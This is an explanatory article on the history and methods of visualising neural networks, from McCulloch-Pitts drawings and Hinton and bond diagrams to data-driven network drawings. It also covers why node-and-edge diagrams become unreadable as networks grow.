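# Visualising neural networks: from node-and-edge diagrams to feature visualisation

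## What a neural network contains and what a picture of it can show

An artificial neural network is a computer program that works out its answer by passing numbers through many small, similar units, also called neurons. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, counting some more heavily than others, and sends on a single number. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets how heavily each number counts, adjusting these settings over many examples until the answers come out right. An engineer can look up every number in the resulting program and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

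Pictures are one way to address that difficulty. A node-and-edge diagram shows units as points and the connections between them as lines. A block diagram shows a whole group of units as one box. Feature visualisation leaves out the connections and uses example inputs, mostly images, to show what some part of the network responds to. Judging any of these pictures requires some idea of what a network contains.

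### Units, weights and layers

The output of a unit is its activation. For a unit *j* that receives input from several other units *i*, the usual formula is

*a*ⱼ = *f* ( Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ )

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of a sending unit, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*. Activity in *i* pushes *j* up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative. The bias *b*ⱼ is a constant that makes unit *j* easier or harder to turn on. The sum in brackets is the unit's net input, which the activation function *f* turns into the unit's output.

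In the oldest models, *f* is a step function, so the unit outputs 1 if its net input is above zero and 0 otherwise. Older papers often use a threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed, so a threshold of 1.5 is the same as a bias of −1.5. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the chapter that set out a practical way to train networks with several layers, mentions in a footnote that the bias can also be treated as a weight from an extra unit that is always on. Weights are then the only adjustable numbers in the network.

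Rumelhart and colleagues' training method changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error, so it needs an activation function with a usable slope. A step function has none because it is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it is vertical. They mostly instead used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many later networks use a simpler function that passes positive net inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

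Units are usually arranged in layers. In the layered networks of the 1986 chapter, the input units form the bottom layer and the output units form the top one. The units in between, called hidden units, take input from lower layers and send output to higher ones. To run such a network, a computer calculates the activations of one layer, then uses them to calculate those of the next, until it reaches the top.

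Networks that process images often contain convolutional layers. Each unit in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, say three pixels by three, and all the units in a group apply the same nine weights to different patches. This shared set of weights is called a filter, and applying it at every position is called convolution. Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The weighted sum of the pixels is 3 on a patch with a dark left column (pixels of 0) and a bright right column (pixels of 1), and 0 on an evenly grey patch. The filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right, anywhere in the image.

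A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces. A three-by-three filter fits in 900 positions on a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, so the channel contains 900 units, with 8,100 connections between them and the image. These connections share nine weights, which together with a bias make only ten adjustable numbers. Because all 900 units apply the same filter at different positions, researchers often treat the channel as a single unit. A layer normally has many channels, and a filter in the next layer takes input from all of them, so a three-by-three filter above 64 channels has 576 weights.

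### A network that fits in one drawing

The exclusive-or problem is about the smallest task for which a network needs a hidden unit. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the input pairs that overlap least, 00 and 11, must give the same output.

A single step unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), whatever its weights. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold θ. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must turn on when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit turns on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off.

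Adding one hidden unit solves this problem. In the example network that Rumelhart and colleagues drew, each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of +1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and the output unit a threshold of 0.5. These five weights and two thresholds are the network's only parameters, and a reader can work through the four possible inputs by hand in a minute.

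| Inputs | Net input to hidden unit | Hidden unit (threshold 1.5) | Net input to output unit | Output unit (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on. Its weight of −2 then cancels the +2 that the output unit gets directly from the inputs.

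The drawing, with the weights written on the arrows and the thresholds in the circles, is a complete description in the sense that a reader can use it to rebuild the network exactly and predict its output for any input. The reader also needs to know that these are step units, which a one-line caption can explain.

### Four things to picture

Without the numbers, the drawing shows only the architecture, meaning which units exist and which of them connect. This leaves out much of the network. When Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, 558 passes through the four input patterns produced a solution very different from the one above. The weights were about −6.4 from each input unit to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input unit to the output unit, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output unit. Positive biases kept the hidden and output units on unless their inputs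 turned them off.

This network also solves exclusive-or, but in a different way. When both inputs are off, the hidden unit is on and keeps the output unit off. A single active input turns the hidden unit off, and that input's own weight of −4.2 is too weak to overcome the output unit's bias, so the output is on. Two active inputs together contribute −8.4, which is enough to turn the output off, so the bias must lie roughly between 4.2 and 8.4. Without their numbers, the drawings of this network and the hand-built one are identical, even though the hidden unit detects the absence of both inputs here and the presence of both in the hand-built version.

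Networks with the same architecture, and therefore the same drawing of units and lines, can differ in whether they work. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a version with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. It nearly always learned the exclusive-or problem, but it got stuck twice in hundreds of runs. In the stuck state, which it reached after 6,587 presentations of each input, the output unit gave 0.5, halfway between yes and no, for two of the four inputs.

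A picture can also show the learned weights, which are separate from the architecture. Some displays are designed for this, such as Hinton diagrams, which draw each weight as a square, and bond diagrams, which draw the weights as triangles between units.

The table of the hand-built network also shows activations and what each unit responds to. Each row gives the activations on one input. For the input 1, 1, the hidden unit is at 1 and the output unit is at 0. A picture of activations likewise shows what happened in the network on one input, and the next input may produce a very different pattern. Each column shows which inputs one unit responds to. The hidden unit's column contains a single 1, in the bottom row, so the unit comes on only for the input 1, 1. Feature visualisation is an attempt to learn something about such a column in a network whose table is too big to write out.

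The table gets too big almost immediately. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^784 forms, a number with 237 digits. A computer can still fill in any row, since the architecture, weights and activation function together determine every activation on every input, but nobody can read a whole column. People see only a handful of entries that somebody chose, and the method of choosing them matters a great deal.

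The inference is also much weaker in the other direction, from behaviour to weights. Neither one row nor the whole output column determines the weights. The hand-built and trained networks both compute exclusive-or (once the trained network's outputs are rounded to 0 or 1), but the hidden unit plays a different role in each. A picture of what a part responds to is therefore evidence about behaviour, and identifying the mechanism takes further work.

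### Where the drawing convention came from

Drawings of circles and lines are older than trainable networks. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the nerve cell as a device that either fires or does not, and showed how to build logical statements out of such cells. Their only figure shows a set of small nets with numbered cells, accompanied by one or more formulas for each net. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, explains how to read them. A dot beside a cell marks a contact that excites it, an open circle marks one that inhibits it, and a cell needs two exciting contacts at once to fire. A cell that should fire when either of two others does therefore needs two dots from each, while a cell that should wait for both needs only one from each. The dots act as weights that a reader can count. Liu (2024), in *Notes for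 a talk on the history of neural networks*, restates the model in modern terms as a network with whole-number weights and biases and activations of 0 or 1.

One of these nets models the illusion that a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for only a moment. Neuron 1 is a heat receptor, neuron 2 is a cold receptor, and neuron 3 represents the sensation of heat. According to the formula, neuron 3 fires at time *t* if neuron 1 fired one step earlier, or if neuron 2 fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. A single pulse from the cold receptor meets the second condition, so neuron 3 fires, signalling heat. Neuron 3 also fires once after a longer period of cold ends, which anyone can work out from the drawing alone.

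McCulloch and Pitts showed that one can calculate a net's next state from such a drawing, the net's present state and any input from outside, but cannot in general calculate its previous state. If a cell fires when either of two others does, for example, its firing doesn't show which one fired. They also observed that indefinitely many differently wired nets can produce any given behaviour of this kind. The two exclusive-or networks are an example.

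Abraham notes that the neurons in the drawings bear little resemblance to real ones. According to Schmitt, in *Introduction to ‘Blueprints for Intelligence’*, McCulloch's daughter Taffy, then about seventeen, sketched the drawings at the family's kitchen table. Schmitt, however, finds her triangular cell bodies reminiscent of the brain drawings of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who argued in the late 1880s that nerve cells are separate units.

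Cajal's anatomical drawings were already partly circuit drawings. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (García-Lorenzo, Herreras and DeFelipe, 2025) reproduces his 1891 schemes of the retina and the olfactory system, in which arrows along the fibres show the direction of the nerve current. His pupil Rafael Lorente de Nó went further in 1938. He drew a chain of cortical cells without most of their branches and, beside it, a still simpler version that showed little more than the cells and their connections.

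It is less clear how directly all this influenced artificial networks. García-Lorenzo and colleagues see Cajal's ideas throughout the early papers but concede that those papers did not explicitly acknowledge his influence. There is somewhat better evidence for Lorente de Nó's influence, since Liu quotes a later recollection in which McCulloch credits him with showing the importance of closed loops of neurons. The evidence for an influence on how the networks were drawn is mainly the resemblance between the drawings.

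*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a model of a learning brain in which a "retina" of sensory points feeds a set of association cells, and these feed a few response cells. Much of the wiring is random by design, so a drawing of every connection would show only one of the many networks that could be built on the same plan. Rosenblatt wanted a theory of all of them, so he replaced McCulloch and Pitts's logic with probability.

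Rosenblatt used separate pictures for the architecture and for the activations. One figure shows only the organisation, as a row of areas from the retina to the responses with arrows between them. Another shows sample connections in a simplified perceptron, with broken lines for the inhibitory ones. A companion figure shows the same perceptron as a Venn diagram of overlapping sets of cells, with shading for the sets that are active for one of its two responses. Two more show stages in the network's reaction to a stimulus, with active units as solid black dots. None of the figures gives the strengths of particular connections, which change as a perceptron learns.

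## Diagrams of every weight in the 1980s and 1990s

Rosenblatt's figures left out the connection strengths. By the mid-1980s, researchers could train networks with hidden units, and they wanted to see what weights the training had produced. One of the earliest displays of these weights left out the lines between units.

### The Hinton diagram

*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) described a network whose units switch on and off at random. A unit with net input *x* is on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where the "temperature" *T* controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature every unit is on about half the time, and at a low temperature a unit with a positive net input is nearly always on. Each connection has the same weight in both directions.

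They tested their training method on small "encoder" problems. The 4-2-4 encoder has two groups of four visible units, V₁ and V₂, with two hidden units between them. In each training example (apart from deliberate noise), one unit of V₁ and the unit in the same position in V₂ are on, and the other six are off. The two groups have no direct connection, so V₂ can match V₁ only if the hidden units carry the information across. The two hidden units, each on or off, have four joint states, which is just enough to give each position its own code.

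Every visible unit connects to the three others in its group and to both hidden units, but the hidden units do not connect to each other. That makes 12 connections within the two groups and 16 to the hidden units, or 28 in all. With the ten biases, the network has 38 adjustable numbers.

Ackley and colleagues used what they called a "recursive notation" instead of drawing and labelling 28 lines. The figure has ten shaded boxes, one for each unit, arranged like the network, with four in the top row for V₁, two in the middle for the hidden units and four in the bottom row for V₂. Each box is a small map of the whole network, with ten places in the same arrangement, which gives it the outline of a capital I. A square at one of these places stands for the connection between the box's own unit and the unit at that place. White squares are positive weights, black squares are negative ones, and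 a larger square means a larger weight. Units have no connections to themselves, so the place for the box's own unit holds its bias.

For example, the weight between the first and fourth units of V₁ appears in the first unit's box, which is the leftmost in the top row. The top right corner of that box is the place for the fourth unit, and the large black square there represents a weight of −30. The same square appears in the top left corner of the rightmost box in that row, because each connection is drawn in the boxes of both units it joins. The ten boxes have 100 places in total. The 28 weights, each drawn twice, fill 56 of these, and the biases fill ten. The other 34 are empty because 17 pairs of units have no connection.

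Because every weight is drawn twice, each unit's box contains all the numbers that affect that unit. The two places in the middle row of a visible unit's box show its code. A white square means that the visible unit and the corresponding hidden unit tend to be on together, and a black square means that one tends to turn the other off. In the trained network, each of the four units in V₁ has a different combination of black and white, and the unit in the same position in V₂ has the same combination. The hidden units therefore form a two-digit binary code for the position.

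The second unit in each group has two black squares, so its code is "both off". The other visible units get positive input from any hidden unit that is on in their code, but this one gets none. A positive bias compensates, and it appears as a white square at the unit's own place in its box. The hidden units' boxes also show the codes. In each of these boxes, the top row shows the weights to V₁ and the bottom row the weights to V₂, and both rows have two white and two black squares in the same order.

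Ackley and colleagues also drew the same network at earlier stages of training. After four learning cycles, nearly all the weights were negative. These weights stop more than one unit in a group from being on at once, which cuts the number of likely patterns over the eight visible units from 256 to 16. After 60 cycles, the hidden units had sizeable weights to every visible unit, but the first and fourth positions had the same code. When the network ran without any input, those two units often came on together, which went against the training examples, so the procedure kept lowering the weight between them. It changed each weight by 2 per cycle, so this weight took at least 15 cycles to reach the −30 shown in the final figure, drawn after 120 cycles.

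The final figure shows one of many solutions, since the four codes can be assigned to the four positions in 24 ways that all work equally well. Training reached a solution in all 250 runs, taking a median of 110 cycles and at most 1,810.

The notation worked just as well for a 4-3-4 encoder, whose third hidden unit gives it eight possible codes for four positions. Training spread the codes out until every pair differed in at least two hidden units, which a reader can check by comparing the middle rows of the boxes. This check would be much harder for the 40-10-40 encoder that Ackley and colleagues also trained. That network has 2,360 connections, and a complete diagram would need 90 boxes with 90 places each. To compare its codes, they instead treated the ten weights between each visible unit and the hidden units as a vector and measured the angles between vectors. No two codes had a cosine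 above 0.73, whereas many pairs reached 0.8 or more when the same weights were randomly rearranged.

### Reading one unit at a time

Other researchers soon called these displays Hinton diagrams. A well-known example comes from Hinton and Sejnowski's 1986 chapter *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, which describes a network for detecting shifts. The input is two rows of eight units. The second row repeats the pattern in the first, either unchanged or moved one place left or right, wrapping around at the ends. Three other units stand for the three possible shifts, and the network has to turn on the correct one. No single input unit carries any information about the shift, so the 24 hidden units have to respond to combinations of inputs.

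Hinton and Sejnowski drew boxes for the hidden units only. Two long rows of squares in each box show the weights to the two input rows. The four squares above these rows show the three weights to the shift units and the threshold.

One especially readable box has large white squares for the fourth unit in the first row, the fifth unit in the second row, and the unit that represents a shift to the right. A pattern that moves one place to the right carries an active fourth unit to the fifth place, so this hidden unit detects one piece of evidence for that shift. It also has negative weights, which inhibit it when something else could explain the coincidence. For example, if the fifth unit in the first row is on, it could account for the active fifth unit in the second row without any shift.

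Without any lines, the box shows which inputs turn the unit on and which answer it supports, so the reader can study one box at a time. Researchers later read the first-layer filters of image networks in much the same way. But the method depends on the hidden units being connected directly to the input, so that every square corresponds to a place in the input that the reader already understands. In a network with several hidden layers, most boxes would show connections to other hidden units, and the reader would first have to work out what those units do.

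### The bond diagram

In *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), Wejchert and Tesauro returned to showing the network's layout, objecting that the data in a Hinton diagram may be only indirectly related to the network's structure. They were at IBM, studying small layered networks trained with the method of Rumelhart and colleagues.

Their bond diagram is based on a node-and-edge diagram. Each unit is a circle whose area is proportional to its threshold. Each connection is a triangle that starts at one unit and points towards the other, and its length shows the size of the weight. On screen, positive weights were red and negative ones blue. The printed version is in shades of grey and marks negative weights with diagonal lines. The triangles could also show how fast each weight was changing, so the diagram could be used to animate learning.

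The majority function, the simpler of their examples, outputs 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. In the bond diagram of a trained network, all the triangles are positive and nearly the same length, since every input counts equally and should have the same weight. The output unit is a large disc because its threshold has to offset about half the sum of the weights. With five inputs and weights of 2, for instance, three active inputs give a net input of 6 and two give 4, so the threshold should be about 5.

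The symmetry task is harder. A network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output has to recognise patterns whose right half mirrors the left. Wejchert and Tesauro began with an easier version in which every pattern was either symmetric or anti-symmetric (each input differed from its mirror image). Any one mirrored pair is then enough to give the answer, and the trained network relied on a single pair. When they trained a network on all possible patterns, the bond diagram showed the same arrangement repeated at different sizes. The outer pair of inputs had the longest triangles, but which pair came out strongest depended on the random starting weights.

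The sizes have to differ because equal weights would let some asymmetric patterns cancel too. Suppose a hidden unit has the weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. Any symmetric pattern gives a net input of 0, because each active input cancels its mirror image. Each mismatched pair contributes ±4, ±2 or ±1, and no combination of these adds up to 0. If the weights were 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, turning on just the first and fifth inputs would also give 0, so the unit would respond to this asymmetric pattern as it would to a symmetric one. A Hinton diagram would contain the same six numbers, but the nested pairs are easy to see in a bond diagram because the matching triangles sit on the matching inputs.

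Wejchert and Tesauro also wanted to follow training from start to finish, and they thought Hinton diagrams were poorly suited to this. Their trajectory diagram shows all of a unit's weights as one moving point. The program gives each weight its own direction in the plane, like a spoke of a wheel, and treats its value as an arrow along that spoke. The sum of the arrows gives the position of the point, which leaves a trail of dots as the weights change. The point's colour shows the network's error at that moment.

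They acknowledged that reducing many numbers to two loses information. With three spokes at equal angles, the weights 1, 1, 1 and the weights 0, 0, 0 both land in the centre. Readers therefore can't recover the weights from the diagram, but it can show whether two runs, or two units, develop in similar ways.

Wejchert and Tesauro's animations of the symmetry network showed patterns in training that a picture of the final weights would have missed. When training succeeded, the trails of the two hidden units either matched or ran in opposite directions. Both arrangements can solve the problem. With opposite weights, one unit can turn on for positive sums and the other for negative ones, and the output stays on only if both are off. With matching weights but different thresholds, one unit can turn on just below 0 and the other just above it, and the output detects sums that fall between the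 two thresholds. When training failed, one hidden unit usually followed a normal path while the other diverged early. Some of the second unit's weights had the wrong sign, and the training procedure could not correct them. Training settled the signs early and mostly adjusted sizes afterwards. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested that starting the weights in the right directions might help, but they did not test this or say how many runs they had watched.

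On Wejchert and Tesauro's ordinary workstation, the software was fast enough for real-time interaction only with very small networks, typically of up to 30 weights, so they moved larger ones to a more powerful graphics machine. Faster computers soon removed this limit. But they did not expect the bond diagram itself to work for networks with thousands of units and tens of thousands of weights, and were already looking into other techniques for these.

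### Objections to both displays

Craven and Shavlik (1992), in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, surveyed existing displays, including Hinton, bond and trajectory diagrams, and plots that show how single units divide up the space of possible inputs. They thought networks were hard to understand because a large number of real-valued parameters encode what a network has learned, and that viewing these parameters as pictures would help. They also worked on networks that are easier to picture. In their "knowledge-based" networks, a set of roughly correct rules determines the layout and starting weights, so a reader can relate the picture to symbolic rules.

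In *Applying visualization techniques to the development of real-world artificial neural networks applications* (1992), Whittington and Spracklen complained that researchers had kept to comparatively simple displays, such as "Hinton boxes", and had generally ignored techniques from other areas of research.

*NVIS* (Streeter, 2000), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, drew on Craven and Shavlik's survey when planning a new visualisation program. In the chapter *Preliminary Research*, Streeter criticises Hinton diagrams for not showing how the units connect. A reader may be able to work out what each unit does, but will find it hard to see how the units interact. This is slightly unfair to the 1985 version, in which the place of each square identifies the unit at the other end of the connection. An empty place usually means no connection, although a weight of zero would look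 the same. Even so, to follow a signal from input to output, the reader has to go from box to box and find the right place in each one, whereas in a bond diagram the reader can follow the triangles.

Streeter also complains that Hinton diagrams use area to show the size of a weight. If one weight is four times another, its square is only twice as wide, and people judge areas less accurately than lengths. The bond diagram uses length for weights but still uses area for biases, so it is hard to compare a bias with a weight. This comparison is easier in the 1985 diagram, which shows both as squares. The triangles in a bond diagram also take up a lot of room when the weights are large.

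The objection that mattered most for later work is that bond diagrams don't show activations. Streeter argued that without a concrete input to follow, it is difficult to tell how a network solves a problem or why it fails. The same is true of Hinton diagrams. Both show the network's fixed weights, so the reader has to calculate the activations for any given input.

Commercial and shareware programs of the 1990s tried various solutions to these problems, but none fully satisfied Streeter. QwikNet drew each bias like a weight, as a line from an extra unit, which made biases and weights comparable but added more lines. It also sorted the weights into seven colours, from red for strongly negative to magenta for strongly positive, and readers needed the legend to know the order. EasyNN, which Streeter liked best, drew larger weights as thicker lines and put a small bar chart of the current activity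 inside each unit. But thick lines soon hide one another, and the bar charts are illegible if the units are too small.

Streeter's prototype showed the size of a weight by the brightness of its line, and a unit's activation by a white circle inside the unit. Streeter illustrated the problem of scale with pictures of three networks in which every unit connects to every other. The networks had 15, 30 and 60 units, which gave 105, 435 and 1,770 connected pairs.

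The program was meant to improve on earlier node-and-edge and Hinton diagrams, but the published version uses forms of both. In *NVIS* (2001), Streeter, Ward and Alvarez supplement the node-and-edge drawing of a network with what they call a compact matrix representation. *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015), which calls the tool N2VIS, describes this as a grid in which each cell is one weight and its colour shows the weight's size. The grid is close to a Hinton diagram with colours in place of squares.

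### Drawing the network for selected data

In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) raised another objection to NVIS. It drew the raw weights, but a large weight does not necessarily make an input important. They also thought people learned too little from looking at a network without its data. In their system, the user selects some data and the program redraws the network to show what matters for that selection.

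One of their networks classified points in a three-dimensional scan of a head as brain or not brain. It had 11 inputs for each point: its brightness, how sharply the brightness changed there, the brightness of six neighbouring points, and three coordinates. When the user selected a point outside the brain, the drawing showed thick connections from the inputs for its position and brightness. For a point inside the brain, almost every input had thick connections except the one for how sharply the brightness changed. The weights were the same in both drawings, so a Hinton or bond diagram would have looked the same for both points, and the user could not have seen which connections mattered for each.

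Tzeng and Ma set the thickness of each connection from an input to a hidden unit by multiplying its weight by the weight from that hidden unit to the output. Suppose an input has weights of 8 and 1 to two hidden units, whose weights to the output are 0.1 and 2. The products are 0.8 and 2, so the route through the second hidden unit is stronger, even though the first connection would stand out in a bond diagram.

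When the user selected a whole set of data, the program also estimated how important each input was, using a method that G. David Garson had published in 1991. It starts from the same products. For input *i*, hidden unit *j* and output *o*, Tzeng and Ma give these steps:

*c*ᵢⱼₒ = *w*ᵢⱼ *w*ⱼₒ

*r*ᵢⱼₒ = |*c*ᵢⱼₒ| / Σₖ |*c*ₖⱼₒ|

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼₒ

*RI*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ / Σₖ *S*ₖ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, and *w*ⱼₒ is the weight from hidden unit *j* to output *o*. The subscripts are in the reverse order from those in the earlier formula for a unit's activation. The product *c* measures one route from input to output. The share *r* divides this by the total for all routes through the same hidden unit. *S* is the sum of an input's shares over all the hidden units, and the last step rescales these sums so that the relative importances *RI* add up to 1.

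The table continues the example with a second input, B.

| Route to the output | Weight into hidden unit | Weight to output | Product *c* | Share *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A through hidden unit 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B through hidden unit 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| A through hidden unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B through hidden unit 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |

Input A has shares of 0.80 and 0.25, which add up to 1.05, and B has 0.20 and 0.75, which add up to 0.95. The relative importances are therefore 52.5% for A and 47.5% for B. But the products themselves add up to 2.8 for A and 6.2 for B, so by that measure B is more than twice as important.

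The formula ranks A higher because the weight to the output cancels in the second step. Every product that goes through the same hidden unit contains this weight, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Hidden unit 1 then counts as much as hidden unit 2, although it has hardly any effect on the output. The purpose of multiplying the weights was to correct for the next layer. The products *c* make that correction, but the method in this form does not.

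Garson's method also ignores the signs of the weights. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the formula adds both effects to the input's importance, even if they cancel. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004), Olden, Joy and Death tested several measures of importance on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The best measure used the raw weights, including their signs, from input to hidden unit and from hidden unit to output.

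Tzeng and Ma adjusted Garson's method to the selected data. They pointed out that the weights alone are misleading, because an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same influence as one with large values. They described the adjustment as dividing each weight by the input's average value over the selection, but by their own reasoning the program should multiply. An input of 0.1 with a weight of 10 contributes as much as an input of 1 with a weight of 1, and only multiplication makes the two equal.

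The drawings were still useful in practice. In another network, trained to find boundaries between materials in the scan, Tzeng and Ma sized each hidden unit by its share of the total hidden-unit activation on the average input. They then removed four of the smallest units, which reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%. This is good evidence that those four units mattered little for the task, but weaker evidence that the drawing identified the right units to remove, because Tzeng and Ma did not report what happened if they removed four larger ones instead. The size also leaves out the weight from the hidden unit to the output, so a very active unit with almost no effect on the output would look important.

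Tzeng and Ma had a better check for the inputs, which was to train further networks on different sets of them. In a drawing of a brain network with 20 hidden units, a point's own brightness and its rate of change had no visible connections, because their weights fell below the threshold for drawing a line. Leaving out these two inputs made little difference to the error, while training on them alone left a high error that had stopped falling. The drawing was therefore right about this network, but in networks with a small hidden layer the two inputs mattered more than the neighbouring points did. Tzeng and Ma's explanation is that only a larger network can work out both quantities from the neighbours.

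To try a larger case, they trained a network to recognise spam. It had 82 inputs, most of them words from the messages, and 100 hidden units, giving 8,200 connections between those two layers alone. They drew it for a selection of spam from the 400 training messages. The large circles for "free" and "need" showed that these words helped most to tell spam from ordinary mail. The circle for "http" was red because the term appeared in nearly all the spam, but smaller because ordinary mail often contained it too. "Information" was about equally common in both, so its circle was very small.

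All of these findings came from the circles. Tzeng and Ma acknowledged that so many units and connections made the drawing cluttered and hard to study. They moved the input circles out of the network to a separate panel, ordered from the rarest word in spam to the most common. The circles kept their sizes and colours, but the panel had no connections.

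## Why node-and-edge diagrams become unreadable as networks grow

Tzeng and Ma's spam network had only 182 units in its first two layers, but its drawing was too cluttered to study. The number of connections grows much faster than the number of units, and the number of crossings between connections grows faster still.

### Counting lines and crossings

Suppose two layers of *m* and *n* units are drawn as parallel rows, and every unit in one row connects to every unit in the other. Each of the *m* units has *n* lines, so the drawing has *mn* lines.

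To count the crossings, choose any two units in the top row and any two in the bottom row. Four lines join them. The line between the two left-hand units and the line between the two right-hand units never meet. The other two lines are diagonals, and they must cross. Each choice of two units from each row therefore adds exactly one crossing. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 ways to choose two units out of *m*, so the total is

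crossings = *m*(*m* − 1)/2 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

| Units in the two layers | Lines | Crossings | Average crossings per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 12 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 2,025 | 40.5 |
| 82 and 100 | 8,200 | 16,438,950 | about 4,010 |
| 784 and 100 | 78,400 | 1,519,333,200 | about 38,800 |

The top row is the size of Wejchert and Tesauro's symmetry network (without its output unit), and the third is Tzeng and Ma's spam network. The last could be a network with a 28-by-28-pixel input image and a modest hidden layer. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, its input units would be less than two and a half pixels apart.

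Doubling the size of both layers multiplies the lines by four and the crossings by about sixteen. Changing the order of the units within a row does not change either number.

Moving the units out of two rows helps a little. Suppose ten input units lie on a horizontal line, five on each side of its centre, and ten hidden units lie on a vertical line through the same centre, five above and five below. Each quarter of the drawing then has 10 × 10 = 100 crossings, which makes 400 in all instead of 2,025. Samal (2007) describes the conjecture that no drawing can have fewer crossings than this arrangement. Its general formula gives no crossings for 6 and 2 units, but about 376 million for 784 and 100, roughly a quarter of the two-row total. The reader also can no longer see the direction from input to output, which is the main advantage of rows.

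Real networks soon outgrew the last row of the table. The 4-2-4 encoder of 1985 has 38 weights and biases, and the 40-10-40 encoder has 2,450. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, has about 60 million. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about a trillion. Reading one number per second, a person would need 38 seconds for the small encoder, 41 minutes for the large one, nearly two years for AlexNet and more than 31,000 years for Kimi K2.5.

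### How large a drawing people can read

People lose the ability to follow lines long before the lines merge into a solid block. Researchers have tested this with drawings of many kinds of network, including friendships, recipes and computer-generated graphs, but most of the networks were small. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, surveyed 152 studies and found that three quarters used networks with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. The studies of larger networks mostly tested interactive tools that showed only a small part of the network at a time.

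Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, looked for the point at which people fail to find the shortest path between two nodes. They showed 42 network drawings to 22 people with a background in computer science. The drawings had 25 to 175 nodes, and two, four or six edges per node. Two nodes were orange, and participants had to find the shortest path between them and count the nodes along it. They could answer "unsure", but could not use the mouse to trace a path or highlight anything.

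Participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a drawing reached 100 nodes with two edges per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six. With six edges per node and 75 nodes or more, only about one answer in six was right, no better than guessing. Pupil size and most measures of brain activity rose with task difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had given up.

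All three limits correspond to drawings with 200 to 300 edges. Two fully connected layers of 15 units each already have 225. The comparison is rough, because the drawings tested were not of layered networks, and the shortest path between units in adjacent, fully connected layers is always a single edge. Someone studying a neural network wants to know which edges are strong and where they lead. To see this, they must also be able to tell the edges apart, which the tests suggest becomes difficult at a few hundred edges.

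In one experiment, the numbers of nodes, edges and crossings each accounted alone for about 70% of the variation in difficulty between drawings. The length and straightness of the shortest path were poor predictors, perhaps because participants had to examine so many other paths. Because larger networks also had more crossings, the experiment cannot separate the effect of crossings from that of network size.

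Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket (2014), in *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?*, tested the effect of crossings by comparing drawings of the same network. They ran a layout program 10,000 times on each network, then kept the drawing with the fewest crossings and another with about twice as many. Sixteen people answered questions about both, such as which node had the most connections. In networks of 40 nodes, the extra crossings made people less accurate and raised the average time for a correct answer from 49 to 57 seconds. In networks of 120 nodes, the time rose from 58 to 62 seconds, but neither this increase nor the loss of accuracy was statistically significant.

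The second result comes from too few participants to prove that crossings are harmless in large drawings, but it does suggest that a tidier layout helps less there. In a pilot test with six people, Kobourov and colleagues used only the layouts with the fewest crossings, and accuracy still fell from 85% for sparse networks of 100 nodes to 39% for denser ones of 150.

### Replacing the lines with a grid

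A matrix display avoids edge crossings. It has a row and a column for each node, and a mark in a cell means that the nodes for that row and column are connected. Hinton diagrams and the coloured grid in NVIS use the same idea for weights.

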